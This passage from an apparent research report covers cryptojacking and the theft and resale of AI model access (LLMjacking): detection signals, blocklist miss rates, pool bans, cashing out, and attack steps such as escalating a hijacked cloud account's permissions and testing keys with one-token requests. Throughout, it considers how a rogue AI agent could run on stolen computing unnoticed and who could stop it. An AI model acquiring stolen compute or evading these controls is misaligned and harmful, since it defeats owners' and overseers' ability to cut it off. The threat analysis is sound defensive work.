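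Traffic to a pool is harder to avoid, because a miner has to fetch jobs and send back shares for as long as it runs. Most miners use a protocol called Stratum, which sends plain text, so a company that monitors its network can spot them as soon as they connect. But thieves can encrypt the messages or relay them through another server. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found that only 1% of campaigns disguised the pool behind a web address of their own, but 27% of those earning over 10,000 XMR did.

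Mining code is recognisable because all miners of a coin must do the same calculation. The CryptoNight mining algorithm, for example, combines five cryptographic functions, each with a characteristic number of certain operations. An antivirus program can identify a known miner before it starts, though it may miss disguised code.

A cloud provider immediately records each server that a thief starts on a hijacked account. If an account that normally runs ten servers suddenly starts 500, an automatic alert could reach the customer within minutes. But starting 500 servers might look normal for a customer who adds and removes hundreds every day.

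The bill is the last sign to arrive. A cloud customer may wait a month for it, and it may look normal if the thief mined on servers the customer already rented. Mining on the hypothetical desktop from the first section would add about $9 a month to the electricity bill, which a household could easily overlook. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil suggest that electricity companies could look for mining in smart-meter data, but they knew of no system that did so for ordinary computers.

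| Signal | Who can see it | How soon | Specific to mining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady processor load | User, administrator, cloud provider | Minutes, if someone is watching | No |
| Traffic to a pool | Network administrator, pool operator | At the first connection | Yes |
| Mining code | Antivirus program, browser | Before or soon after it starts | Yes |
| New machines | Cloud provider, customer | Minutes, with an alert | No |
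| The bill | Whoever pays | Up to a month or more | No |

A rogue agent running its own model on stolen machines would not contact a pool or contain a miner's code. Defenders would have to rely on high load, new machines and a larger bill, which any heavy use of stolen compute produces. A running AI model would stand out on a small web server, but on a cluster rented for AI work it would look much like the owner's own jobs. Miners can already pass for legitimate heavy work such as model training, as Chakravorty and Elsayed (2026) note in *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection*.

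### What blocklists missed

Browser extensions and ad blockers mostly rely on blocklists of the addresses and file names of known mining scripts. In 2018, several teams tested these lists against mining sites they had found by other means.

| Study | Blocklist | Mining sites checked | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rüth and colleagues | NoCoin, on Alexa's top million | 737 | 608 (82%) |
| Rüth and colleagues | NoCoin, on .org sites | 1,372 | 922 (67%) |
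| Musch and colleagues | NoCoin list for ad blockers | 2,506 | 1,457 (58%) |
| Musch and colleagues | No Coin browser extension | 2,506 | 1,467 (59%) |
| Musch and colleagues | MinerBlock | 2,506 | 1,104 (44%) |
| Konoth and colleagues | Dr. Mine | 785 | 513 (65%) |

Rüth and colleagues found that the blocklist missed 82% of the mining pages they identified by comparing WebAssembly fingerprints with those of about 160 known programs. That figure probably overstates what a person using the blocklist would have missed, because they checked the list against only the first 65 kilobytes of each page's text, whereas a blocker checks every address the browser requests. Musch and colleagues recorded more of each visit and found that what seems to be the same list missed 58%.

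The NoCoin list flagged 993 sites on Alexa's list, but Rüth and colleagues found mining code running on only 129 of them. Some of the others were false alarms caused by a gaming advertisement network. Others may have had miners that didn't load before the browser left the page.

Blocklists also go out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues revisited 1,000 mining sites every three days and found that about 20% of the miners had disappeared within nine days and a third within 15. The two blocklists they tested typically went 10 to 20 days between updates. On average, one list caught 29% of the mining operations and the other 46%.

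Hong and colleagues had found these sites with CMTracker, which detects mining from a page's behavior. It flags a page that spends more than 10% of its running time on known hash functions, or a background thread that repeats the same sequence of calls for more than 30% of its running time. In April 2018 it found 868 mining sites among Alexa's top 100,000, 260% more than the 241 in a public report from February.

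The earlier report didn't necessarily miss 627 sites. Hong and colleagues took the increase as a sign that mining was spreading rapidly, but a better detector would have produced a higher count even if mining hadn't spread. They checked 200 of the flagged pages by hand and found no false alarms, but this check couldn't show how many miners CMTracker missed.

### Why laboratory scores don't give the share caught

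MineSweeper, the detector built by Konoth and colleagues, looks for the cryptographic functions in CryptoNight. In a test on 40 different WebAssembly programs, it flagged all 36 miners and none of the four harmless programs. Four is too few to establish a false alarm rate, because a detector that wrongly flagged a third of harmless programs would still have a one in five chance of flagging none of the four.

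MineSweeper can also measure how often a program uses the processor's cache, a small store of fast memory. Miners loaded data from the cache about 15 times as often as browser games did. On another computer, a miner limited to 20% of the processor still loaded data from the cache 14 times as often as a game. This check is therefore harder to avoid than one based on processor load, but a browser cannot normally read the processor counters needed for it. Monero has since replaced CryptoNight, so MineSweeper's original code fingerprints would not identify Monero's current algorithm.

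*CryptoGuard* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent detector that monitors the requests programs make to a server's operating system. It first looks for suspicious servers and then for the program responsible. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of miners caught, was 96.12% for the first step and 92.26% for the second.

The test was easier than real use. The 123 miners came from a collection of known malware from 2021, and 100 of them belonged to one family. The harmless programs were all web servers and databases, and none did AI training or other heavy calculation. For the first step, Park and colleagues trained the detector on the first 168 seconds of each recording and tested it on the last 90, so the test included no miner it hadn't seen in training.

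Half of the recordings in that first step also came from servers with a miner, whereas in an ordinary data centre mining should be rare. Suppose a detector catches 96% of mining servers and wrongly flags 4% of clean ones. If half the servers are mining, 96% of its alarms are correct. If 100 servers out of 100,000 are mining, it catches 96 of them but also flags 3,996 clean servers:

96 ÷ (96 + 3,996) = 2.3%

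An administrator would have to check about 43 alarms to find one miner, and might well stop checking.

Chakravorty and Elsayed measured this effect on general records of network attacks, because they knew of no public dataset of cloud cryptojacking. In one dataset, attacks made up about 3% of the test events, so a model that never raised an alarm would have classified about 97% of the events correctly. Most of their models caught 97% of the attacks, but about 57% of the alarms were false.

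The detectors also did much worse on unfamiliar attacks. Their accuracy was above 99.5% when the test contained only types of attack they had trained on. When it included new types, accuracy fell to between 77% and 80%, and the detectors missed 32% to 39% of the attacks. None of these attacks was mining, so the numbers do not apply directly to it, but a detector trained on known miners could have the same weakness.

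### How long mining lasts

About 63% of the Monero campaigns that Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil studied lasted less than a year. Among the 15 that earned more than 10,000 XMR, eight (53%) reached four years.

| Monero mined | Under 1 year | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 XMR | 70% | 28% | 2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 100 to 1,000 XMR | 11% | 58% | 25% | 3% | 3% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 XMR | 2% | 42% | 40% | 8% | 9% |
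| Over 10,000 XMR | 0% | 7% | 20% | 20% | 53% |
| All | 63% | 30% | 5% | 1% | 1% |

(The paper's own totals add up to only 90%, so the bottom row combines the other four.)

A campaign that runs longer has more time to earn, so the table doesn't show that the richest operators were better at hiding. Few campaigns could have lasted four years, because the data end in April 2019. Only about 35 are recorded as starting in 2014 or 2015, and 18 campaigns lasted four years. Some short campaigns from that period may be missing because pools had deleted their records.

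These figures are also weak evidence of how quickly anyone detected the mining. A campaign can end because its operator loses interest or fails to update the software, and it can continue long after antivirus companies recognise its files. Every campaign in the study included malware that antivirus programs had flagged, yet some were still earning money when the study ended.

The public evidence on cloud mining consists mostly of individual cases. Park and colleagues mention WatchDog, a miner that operated undetected for two years. The two years refer to the whole operation, and the owners of individual servers may have removed the miner much sooner. Charles Parks's cloud providers questioned his usage, yet his scheme ran for about eight months.

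Such accounts rarely separate mining discovered by monitoring from mining discovered on an invoice, but the difference in cost can be large. The 500 hijacked servers in the earlier example cost $1,000 an hour, so the bill would be $2,000 if an alert stopped them after two hours and $720,000 if nobody noticed until an invoice arrived 30 days later. The delay in detection would also determine how long a rogue agent could use the machines.

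### Estimating what nobody caught

Detected campaigns are not a representative sample of all campaigns. Those that last for years have more chances to be noticed, which makes the typical campaign look longer than it is. The sample also leaves out miners that nobody has noticed, some of which may have run for a very long time. These errors work in opposite directions, and data on detected miners can't show which is larger.

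Running every page in a browser also misses some miners. Of the 2,506 sites that Musch and colleagues identified, 567 were not visibly mining when tested. The team found these only by matching their code or addresses to those of known miners. Some scripts were broken or never started, while others waited for the visitor to do something or appeared only on some visits.

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by taking two samples and counting how many animals appear in both. The same method works for detectors. Musch and colleagues found 2,506 sites and MinerBlock flagged 1,599, with 1,402 in both groups, which gives an estimated total of

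2,506 × 1,599 ÷ 1,402 ≈ 2,858

The two detectors together had found 2,703 sites, so about 155 would have escaped both. But the method assumes that a site missed by one detector is no more likely to be missed by the other. A well-hidden miner would probably escape both, which biases the estimate downward. Some of the sites that only MinerBlock flagged were false alarms or contained dead scripts, which biases it upward.

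Coinhive's output is a better check because it includes coins mined on sites that no detector found. Konoth and colleagues estimated that the mining sites they found earned $188,878 a month, or about 747 XMR at the price they used, $253 a coin. Rüth and colleagues found that Coinhive alone had mined 1,271 XMR in four weeks that spring, even though many of the sites in Konoth's study used rival services.

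The sites that Konoth and colleagues found therefore seem to have produced little more than half as much as Coinhive's pool. Part of the difference arises because Coinhive also earned from its short links and from visitors who had agreed to mine. The estimate of $188,878 also depends on guesses about visitors' computers. Still, the gap suggests that a survey of the million most popular sites missed a substantial part of browser mining. Investigators looking for stolen compute that runs AI models would have no comparable total to check against, because running a model produces no coins.

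## Cashing out: what pools, wallets and exchanges could block

Mining pools, exchanges and banks handle a cryptojacker's earnings on the way to cash. Each can refuse a customer, so in principle they could stop a thief without anyone finding the infected machines.

### What a pool can see

Pool operators can see a miner's wallet address, how fast the miner returns shares, and which IP addresses its machines connect from. Someone mining with their own computers normally connects from a few places, so machines mining for one wallet from thousands of addresses around the world suggest a botnet.

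Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found users of underground forums discussing which pools were "friendly", meaning that they rarely banned botnets. Some recommended keeping a botnet below 2,000 machines. For larger ones, tutorials explained how to set up a proxy, a server that collects the shares from all the infected machines and passes them on, so that the botnet looks like a single miner. Only 3% of campaigns used a proxy, but three of the 15 that earned over 10,000 XMR did.

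Some pools forbid these practices. Hiveon's rules, for example, list proxies and the hijacking of other users' mining machines among the grounds for banning a wallet and freezing its next payout. But a rule against proxies is hard to enforce, because a proxy looks much like one very fast machine.

### Two campaigns reported to the pools

To test how pools would respond to evidence, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil reported the wallets they had found in malware to the largest pools, with proof that included antivirus reports on the files. They then followed the payments to two campaigns: Freebuf, the most profitable in their study, and USA-138, which had mined about 7,000 XMR.

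Freebuf had used several pools at once until April 2018, and after that only minexmr. The researchers reported its wallets in September, and in October minexmr banned two of them. The pool's operator also shared its records with the researchers. One wallet had drawn on 5,352 internet addresses and mined 362.6 XMR, and the other had drawn on 8,099 addresses and mined 1,283.7 XMR. (Addresses are only a rough guide to the number of machines, because a whole office can share one address and a home PC's address can change.)

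Freebuf's operators moved to another pool, ppxmr, which they had used before April. Their income then fell so far that the campaign almost stopped. But Monero changed its mining algorithm on 18 October, the same month as the bans, so we can't tell from the payments how much of the fall each caused.

Minexmr banned USA-138's most active wallet and the operators moved to crypto-pool, but the campaign survived the same algorithm change. Miners in both USA-138 and Freebuf found their pool through web addresses that the operators controlled, so the operators could move a whole botnet to a new pool by changing where an address pointed. But a new algorithm required new software on every machine, so the algorithm change probably did more damage to Freebuf than the bans did.

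The bans also came late. According to the pool's figures, the two Freebuf wallets had mined 1,646 XMR, about 1% of the campaign's total.

After minexmr banned their wallet, the operators of the Smominru botnet kept mining at the same pool with a new one. The old wallet stopped receiving coins on 13 January 2018, and by Proofpoint's dates they were using the new one from about the next day. Smominru lost a third of its hash rate, but the likelier cause is that Proofpoint and its partners were taking over some of the botnet's control addresses at the same time.

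### Why some pools refused

Some pools chose not to ban wallets found in malware. Those that did ban them seem to have considered only the number of connections. Even minexmr, which Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found remarkably cooperative, blocked a wallet only if many machines were using it.

Pools have some reason to be careful about banning wallets. A wallet address in a malicious file doesn't prove who put it there, since anyone could copy a rival's address into malware to get the rival banned. A pool can check a wallet's connections in its own records, but a thief can get around this test by using a proxy or dividing the botnet among several wallets. Using nine wallets would have reduced Freebuf's 8,099 IP addresses to about 900 per wallet.

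Pools also have a financial reason to do nothing, because they take a fee from everything their members mine. A 1% fee on Freebuf's $20 million would have earned its pools about $200,000, and any pool that banned the campaign would have lost its share to a competitor. The researchers saw no sign that pools looked for botnets unprompted.

Coinhive's 30% cut gave it an even stronger motive. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2018) reported that Coinhive mostly ignored complaints from anyone except the owner of a hacked site. When mining continued under cancelled keys, Coinhive blamed its software, saying its servers stored copies of the keys and could not detect when one was no longer valid.

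Coinhive later stopped profiting from cancelled keys. Troy Mursch, a researcher who tracked the service, told KrebsOnSecurity (2019) that most abusers then moved to pools with lower fees. He may have overstated the shift, because when Coinhive closed, it was still on most of the mining sites that Bijmans and colleagues were following.

A few pools could have blocked most of the trade. Of the coins that Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil traced to particular pools, crypto-pool had paid out 59%, dwarfpool 23% and minexmr 10%. Minexmr, which helped the researchers most, had the smallest share of the three, while USA-138 moved to crypto-pool, which had the largest.

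Many campaigns could also have switched pools easily, since about half had used more than one. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil put the share at 97% among campaigns that earned over 1,000 XMR. But they also count seven of those 68 campaigns as using only one pool, so the true share can't be above 90%.

### Using a pool's rules against a botnet

In *Cryptominers' Anatomy*, a series for the internet company Akamai, Dahan (2025) describes two ways to use a pool's automatic defences to get a thief banned without asking the pool.

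One works against botnets that use a proxy. Checking shares takes a lot of a pool's computing power, so most pools temporarily ban an address that keeps sending wrong ones. Dahan wrote a program called XMRogue that exploits this:

1. XMRogue connects to the thief's proxy and poses as another infected machine.
2. It accepts a job and returns a wrong result, but fills in correctly the details that the proxy checks.
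3. The proxy passes the result to the pool as its own work.
4. After several wrong results in a row, the pool bans the proxy, and every machine behind it stops earning.

The proxy hides the botnet from the pool but also gives the botnet a single point of failure. Dahan tried the method on a campaign that had been running for six years. One proxy's hash rate fell from 3.3 million hashes per second to zero, and the whole campaign's income fell by 76%, from an annual rate of almost $50,000 to $12,000. Dahan doesn't say how long income stayed at the lower rate. The operators could have recovered by moving the proxy to a new address.

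The other method targets botnets whose machines connect directly to a pool. Dahan found a pool rule that bans a wallet for an hour if more than 1,000 machines use it. He took a wallet address from a piece of malware and sent thousands of logins using that address. This halted the campaign's mining, but it recovered once he stopped sending logins. The campaign was also very small. Its 22,000 hashes per second would earn about 56 cents a day at the rates in the first section's example.

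Anyone could use the second method against an honest miner whose wallet address they knew. Dahan replies that an honest miner can quickly switch to a new wallet, while a thief has to update the whole botnet.

### Wallets, exchanges and banks

Nobody can refuse a thief a wallet, because any computer can create one without asking a company for permission.

An exchange can refuse to buy the coins, but it needs a reason. It can find one in Bitcoin's public ledger, but a deposit of Monero reveals almost nothing about its history. From 10 July 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) will require exchanges and banks to hold back any transaction they suspect involves the proceeds of crime until they have reported it. They may then go ahead if the authorities give no instructions within three working days. If a botnet mined the coins, the exchange might have no grounds for suspicion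 other than the use of Monero.

The alternative is to refuse Monero from everyone. The same regulation will prohibit exchanges and banks from keeping accounts that hide or obscure transactions, including through "anonymity-enhancing coins". The ban applies to companies, so people will still be able to hold Monero in their own wallets.

Some exchanges have already dropped Monero, including Binance in February 2024. Renwick and Gleasure (2026), in *Are The Regulators Winning The Fight With Anonymity-Enhancing Coins?*, estimated the effect using the synthetic control method, which compares a price with that of a blend of similar assets. They found that the removal significantly lowered Monero's price, with no immediate recovery.

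A lower price reduces what thieves earn, but by less if honest miners leave the network. People also kept buying Monero, and its price rose in early 2025. If an exchange refuses Monero, a thief can swap it for another coin at a service that still accepts it, then sell that coin at the exchange.

Other thieves have stopped using mining pools. The security company Darktrace describes an attacker who instead joined networks that pay members in the network's own tokens, apparently because security tools often detect XMRig, the usual mining program. One network mainly rewards computers for signalling that they are online, and another pays for calculations. Outsiders can't easily see how much the attacker earned. But whoever runs such a network could presumably close his account, and unlike a miner, he couldn't take the same work to a rival.

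Charles Parks, who tricked two cloud providers into giving him $3.5 million of computing, had little trouble cashing out. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York, he moved his earnings through cryptocurrency exchanges, a marketplace for digital collectibles, an online payment provider and ordinary bank accounts. He arranged the transfers to avoid the reports that US law requires for certain transactions. He said he had bought a Mercedes by April 2021, while the scheme was still running.

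The money mattered later, in the prosecution of Parks. Prosecutors charged him with money laundering as well as fraud, though he pleaded guilty only to wire fraud. The judge ordered him to forfeit the car and $500,000, about half of what he had mined. But prosecutors haven't said that the money led them to him, and his unpaid cloud bills are at least as likely to have started the investigation. In the Ukrainian case, a cloud provider approached Europol.

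### When the thief wants the computing itself

These controls depend on the thief wanting money. An AI agent that ran its own model on stolen machines, or used a company's model through someone else's account, would have no shares to submit and no coins to sell, so pools, exchanges and banks would have nothing to refuse.

That is true, but defenders would lose less than it might seem, because these controls seldom stopped anyone for long. Even if minexmr had banned every wallet in the study from the start, it would have blocked only 10% of the coins, and less once the operators had moved elsewhere. The more important questions are whether an agent could do without money and who else could stop it.

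An agent might want to rent a server lawfully, so that no victim could take it back, or to pay a person for help. If it mined to raise the money, it would face the same controls as any other thief. The campaign Dahan disrupted could have paid for nearly three of the earlier example's $48-a-day servers all year before he intervened, and for one server for about eight months afterwards. The agent could avoid exchanges and banks by paying in cryptocurrency where sellers accept it, or raise money in other ways, such as selling stolen access to AI models.

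The company selling the server could then become an obstacle. The hosting company MonoVM, for instance, asks for proof of identity when it detects suspicious activity or a risk of fraud, and may suspend or end the service if the customer refuses. An agent would need forged or borrowed documents to pass such a check, but a customer who pays on time and attracts no complaints might never face one.

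Who could stop an agent depends on how it uses the stolen computing:

| Who could stop it | Mining for money | Using a company's model | Running its own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining pool | Yes | No | No |
| Exchange or bank | Yes, unless the agent spends the coins directly | No | No |
| Model company | No | Yes | No |
| Cloud provider or host | Yes | Yes, where the agent's own program runs | Yes |
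| Network operator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Owner of the machine or account | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An agent that used a company's model through a stolen API key would depend on that company for every token. The company knows which account each request comes from and can close that account. The agent could return with another key, much as Smominru's operators returned with another wallet, but a key is harder to replace because someone has to steal or buy it, while a wallet is free. Unlike a mining pool, the account's owner also has a reason to complain, because the owner gets the bill.

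If the agent had its own model weights, it would need only machines and a connection. Hosts and network operators could cut these off, but they don't always act. Proofpoint reported Smominru's control servers to their host, SharkTech, and got no reply. At least 25 of the machines spreading the botnet appeared to be in a single network, whose operator could have disconnected them all. The victim's bill is also often slow to stop the theft, as in the Parks case.

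Shutting down a server would hurt an agent more than a wallet ban hurts a miner. After a ban, the botnet's operator still controls the infected machines and can point them at another pool. An agent that lost a server would lose the computing power itself and have to move to another suitable machine.

However, if the agent were spread over thousands of unrelated machines, nobody could cut it off in one step the way minexmr cut off the wallet that drew on 8,099 addresses. A hijacked cloud account would give the agent far more suitable hardware, but the provider could shut down hundreds of servers at once.

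## Stolen access to AI models

Security companies call the theft of access to AI models LLMjacking, after large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants. A thief needs an API key, an account with a cloud provider that sells access to models, or a server that already runs a model.

### Keys, accounts and exposed servers

A stolen API key lets the thief use the models it covers, up to the account's spending limit. According to Unit 42, many model companies set no limit, because customers' use is hard to predict and a cut-off would interrupt their work. TechSpot's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes a Mexican team that normally paid Google $180 a month. A thief used one of its keys to run up $82,000 in charges in 48 hours.

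The thief never has a copy of the model, so the customer or the model company can end the theft by cancelling the key.

Large cloud providers sell AI models through the same accounts as their servers, which makes a hijacked account worth more. The thief can switch on models that the customer has never used, so even a company that uses no AI can receive a large bill for it. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports that Google's investigators found several such cases, in which thieves switched on services such as Amazon's Bedrock and ran up the bill within minutes or hours.

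An attack in May 2026, which Business Standard (2026) describes from a CrowdStrike case study, went as follows:

1. The attacker got into a company's cloud account with a long-term access key and checked what the key allowed.
2. The account refused the attacker access to AI models.
3. The attacker obtained temporary credentials and gave them more permissions.
4. In the account's control panel, the attacker completed the steps that the provider requires before a customer can use models.
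5. The attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests to the models in two minutes.

That is about 1,700 requests a second. Many may have failed, because providers usually limit how many requests an account can make per minute.

Cancelling the original key may not be enough to remove such a thief. Unit 42 notes that someone with a privileged account can create new API keys, remove spending limits and turn off usage alerts. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes an attacker who kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts inside a victim's cloud account while watching the billing page to see how much the theft was costing.

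Attackers can use models on exposed servers without a key. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware, doesn't require a password by default, so anyone who can reach an Ollama server over the internet can use its model. Sysdig cites a count of about 175,000 exposed Ollama servers in more than 130 countries. The count doesn't measure how powerful the servers are, and many are probably ordinary computers running small models.

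Unauthorized use of an exposed server slows the machine and may raise the owner's electricity bill, but the owner isn't billed for tokens. No model company sees the requests, so only people who control the machine or its connection can stop them.

| What the thief has | What he can use | What limits him | Who can cut him off |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | Models the key covers | Spending limit and request quota | Customer, model company |
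| Cloud account | Any model the provider sells, and servers | Quotas, some of which he may be able to raise | Customer, cloud provider |
| Exposed server | The model already running there | The machine's speed and memory | Owner, host, network operator |

### How thieves find and test access

Programmers often accidentally leave keys in code they publish, and thieves search for them constantly. The security company Entro Labs tested this by publishing working Amazon keys. GBHackers (2025) reports that attackers began trying them after 17 minutes on average, and after nine minutes in the fastest case.

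Other thieves trick people into handing over access. A group that Google calls UNC6993 built a fake portal for joining a group of AI users. According to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026), the portal sent visitors to the real AI service with instructions to copy a block of data from the service and paste it into the portal. The data proved that the visitor had already logged in, so UNC6993 didn't need a password or a second proof of identity.

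Keys also leak through malicious packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. When a developer installs one, the malware spreads unnoticed to other software they publish and steals credentials from each computer it reaches. Unit 42 believes the credentials stolen in two such campaigns, Shai-Hulud and Miasma, could supply resellers for years.

Antipov (2026) explains in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* that thieves test a key by asking the model for a single token of output. An answer confirms that the key works, and the request costs almost nothing. David reports that one group tested corporate keys this way without setting off the victim's detection tools. A spending alert would probably miss these tests, but the customer could set an alert for one-token requests, which few ordinary programs send.

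Thieves can find exposed servers with the same public search engines that helped attackers find routers. Kaspersky describes an experiment in which a researcher made a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card, look like a powerful AI server. It had no model, only 500 stored answers. The search engine Shodan found it within three hours, and an hour later strangers began testing what it could do. The device received more than 113,000 requests in the following month, but only 23% of them, about 26,000, were aimed specifically at finding AI systems to exploit.

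### How the trade grew

Sysdig published the first report of LLMjacking in May 2024 and calculated that it could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day in the worst case. That September, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* raised the estimate to over $100,000 a day for the most advanced models of the time, such as Claude 3 Opus. The estimate rose because these models were more expensive, so it doesn't show that thieves were making more requests.

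By then thieves had begun enabling AI models in hijacked cloud accounts. Some wanted free access for themselves, while others sold it to people banned by model companies or based in sanctioned countries.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft said the group had collected customers' leaked credentials, altered Microsoft's AI services to produce forbidden content, and sold access. Some buyers made sexual images of celebrities. A court order allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on, so a reseller can lose the site it operates through even if its stolen keys still work.

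In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (2026), Cohen and Fogel of Pillar Security describe a more organised operation, which they documented between December 2025 and January 2026. Bots scan the internet for exposed AI servers, a second set of machines tests the servers two to eight hours later, and a website called silver.inc sells the access. The site advertised more than 30 model providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price and took payment in cryptocurrency or through PayPal.

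The researchers' decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions, or 972 a day. The count covers only decoys, so it doesn't measure how many real servers the thieves used. It also includes other attackers. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for ways into companies' internal systems.

Unit 42 describes a larger resale trade, much of it on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao. The sellers run "transfer stations", servers that stand between their customers and the model companies. Many use free, open-source software, which works roughly like this:

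1. The customer buys credits from the seller and receives a key that works only on the seller's server.
2. The customer's program sends its request there instead of to the model company.
3. The server replaces the seller's key with a real one, often stolen, and forwards the request.
4. The model company answers and charges the owner of the real key.
5. The server passes the answer back and deducts credits from the customer.

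The server can switch between many real keys, so customers may not notice when a victim cancels one. A seller can also save expensive access by secretly sending some requests to a cheaper model. Many customers are developers looking for a low price, or people in countries where the model companies don't offer their services.

*Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that the security company Team Cymru counted more than 10,000 transfer stations that hide malicious AI use originating in China. Companies use similar servers legitimately to reduce their AI costs, and a station can forward requests with keys that its operator paid for. The count is therefore weak evidence of how much access is stolen.

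Techzine reports that the average market price of an AI account doubled in 2026, which suggests that demand is strong. Buyers may have been competing for a limited supply of stolen accounts, or the accounts on sale may have had higher limits.

The figures that companies have published for LLMjacking measure quite different things:

| When | Source | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Sysdig | Up to $46,000 a day | Calculated worst case |
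| September 2024 | Sysdig | Over $100,000 a day | Possible cost with the most advanced models |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Cohen and Fogel | 35,000 sessions | Visits to decoy servers |
| May 2026 | Business Standard, on CrowdStrike's case | Nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes | Requests sent |
| Undated cases | Unit 42 | Nearly $1 million | Charges before the victim stopped the theft |
| 2026 | Google | Up to $1 million | Total charges at some companies |

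They show that the theft became more organised and that victims received very large bills, but not how fast the total grew. The two cases of about $1 million might be the same case.

### Half a million calls in eight hours

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) gives the most detailed account of victims' bills, drawing on break-ins that Mandiant investigated that year. The victims were banks and other financial firms, retailers, and technology and transport companies in the Americas and Asia Pacific. Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026) reports that some victims were charged over $100,000 in a single day, and that the total at some companies reached $1 million before they cut off the thieves.

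UNC6993, the group with the fake portal, got into one cloud account through a misconfigured key and gave itself access to AI models. Antipov reports that the group also tried to create more keys, and that the bill soon passed $100,000. Other attackers used a flaw in the gateway program LiteLLM to gain administrator privileges.

Google found that some criminals specialise in breaking in, while others run resale services that it calls LLM Mixers, which work much like transfer stations. One of them, Jet Night, offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month. Its customers' requests cost one company almost $1 million. In what appears to be the same case, an attacker made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours. If those calls produced the whole bill, each cost

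$1,000,000 ÷ 500,000 = $2

or slightly less, since the bill was a little under $1 million and the calls numbered a little over 500,000.

The true cost per call was probably lower. Antipov presents the calls and the $1 million as one episode, but Sugue reports them separately, and the bill may cover calls made at other times. A million dollars in eight hours would be $125,000 an hour, and Google would presumably have mentioned such a high rate when it gave the daily figure of over $100,000. If the eight hours of calls cost $100,000, each call cost 20 cents.

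Calls through transfer stations seem to be much cheaper. Unit 42 writes that a station can make tens of millions of calls a day, costing hundreds of thousands of dollars. If it made 30 million calls for $300,000, each call would cost one cent.

Both amounts are possible because a call can be almost any length. Suppose a model costs $5 per million tokens read. A short question of 1,000 tokens costs half a cent, before the charge for the answer. A coding agent that sends 400,000 tokens of code and past work costs $2 per call. The number of calls is therefore a poor measure of a theft's size. If all the requests in CrowdStrike's case had succeeded, they would have cost $2,000 at one cent each or $400,000 at $2 each.

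Google contrasts these sudden charges with cryptojacking, which it says uses resources gradually. But mining on hundreds of newly started cloud servers can also run up a large bill quickly. A thief who uses models through a stolen key doesn't have to start any servers, so a quota on servers doesn't stop him.

### What resellers earn compared with miners

A reseller's takings depend on the discount:

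**list price of the stolen service ÷ takings = 1 ÷ (1 − discount)**

At silver.inc's discounts of 40% to 60%, each dollar of revenue corresponds to $1.67 to $2.50 of service at list price. At the largest discount on record, 97%, it corresponds to about $33. The 97% figure comes from ClawBeat's *LLMjacking can run up your business’ AI bill fast* (2026), a machine-written summary of a ZDNet article, and is the upper end of a range, so it may not be typical.

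The next table compares resale with the two mining cases for which the computing cost is known, including the TeamTNT estimate of $53 per dollar mined.

| Use of the stolen service | List price per $1 of takings | Takings from $100,000 of service |
|---|---|---|
| Mining on cloud servers (TeamTNT) | $53 | $1,900 |
| Resale at 97% off | $33 | $3,000 |
| Mining on cloud servers (Parks) | $3.50 | $29,000 |
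| Resale at 60% off | $2.50 | $40,000 |
| Resale at 40% off | $1.67 | $60,000 |

Even at a 97% discount, reselling stolen model access brings in more than 1.5 times as much as mining did at TeamTNT's rate. At silver.inc's prices, it also brings in more than mining did for Parks.

With a flat subscription, the ratio depends on how much each customer uses. Someone who paid Jet Night $60 and used $2,000 worth of models in a month got a 97% discount. Jet Night would have had to sell nearly 17,000 monthly subscriptions to take in the $1 million that one victim was charged. It presumably took in far less from that victim's account.

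Resale also involves costs that mining doesn't. The person who stole the key and the person who runs the server both want a share of the revenue, and the seller has to advertise to find customers. A miner can sell as many hashes as he can compute, but a reseller with $1 million of stolen access and few customers earns very little, and has to sell the access before the victim notices.

Google nevertheless expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over cryptojacking, according to Muncaster, and Sysdig has called LLMjacking "the new cryptomining". Both companies sell protection against it, but the comparison of takings supports their view where thieves can choose between the two. Mining may still be the best option on a machine that gives no access to a model and can't run a useful one.

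A thief who uses the model himself, rather than reselling access at a discount, gets the full $100,000 worth of service, compared with $1,900 from mining at TeamTNT's rate. On 12 June 2026, Sysdig observed an attacker using someone else's exposed model to direct an automated hacking tool. According to CyberScoop, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, with attackers using cheap open models or illicitly resold access.

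A rogue agent would also use the service itself. If a company sold access to the same model the agent ran on, the agent might not need its own copy of the weights. It could keep its instructions and notes on a small server and send them to the model with a stolen key. But the company could search those requests for signs of a rogue agent as well as for stolen keys.

### Intruders who run their own models

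In September 2026, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told the Financial Times that some intruders were installing AI models on victims' servers. This lets them use a model without going through a model company. Installing a model this way is the closest that human criminals and spies have come to what a rogue agent would have to do to run on stolen computing power.

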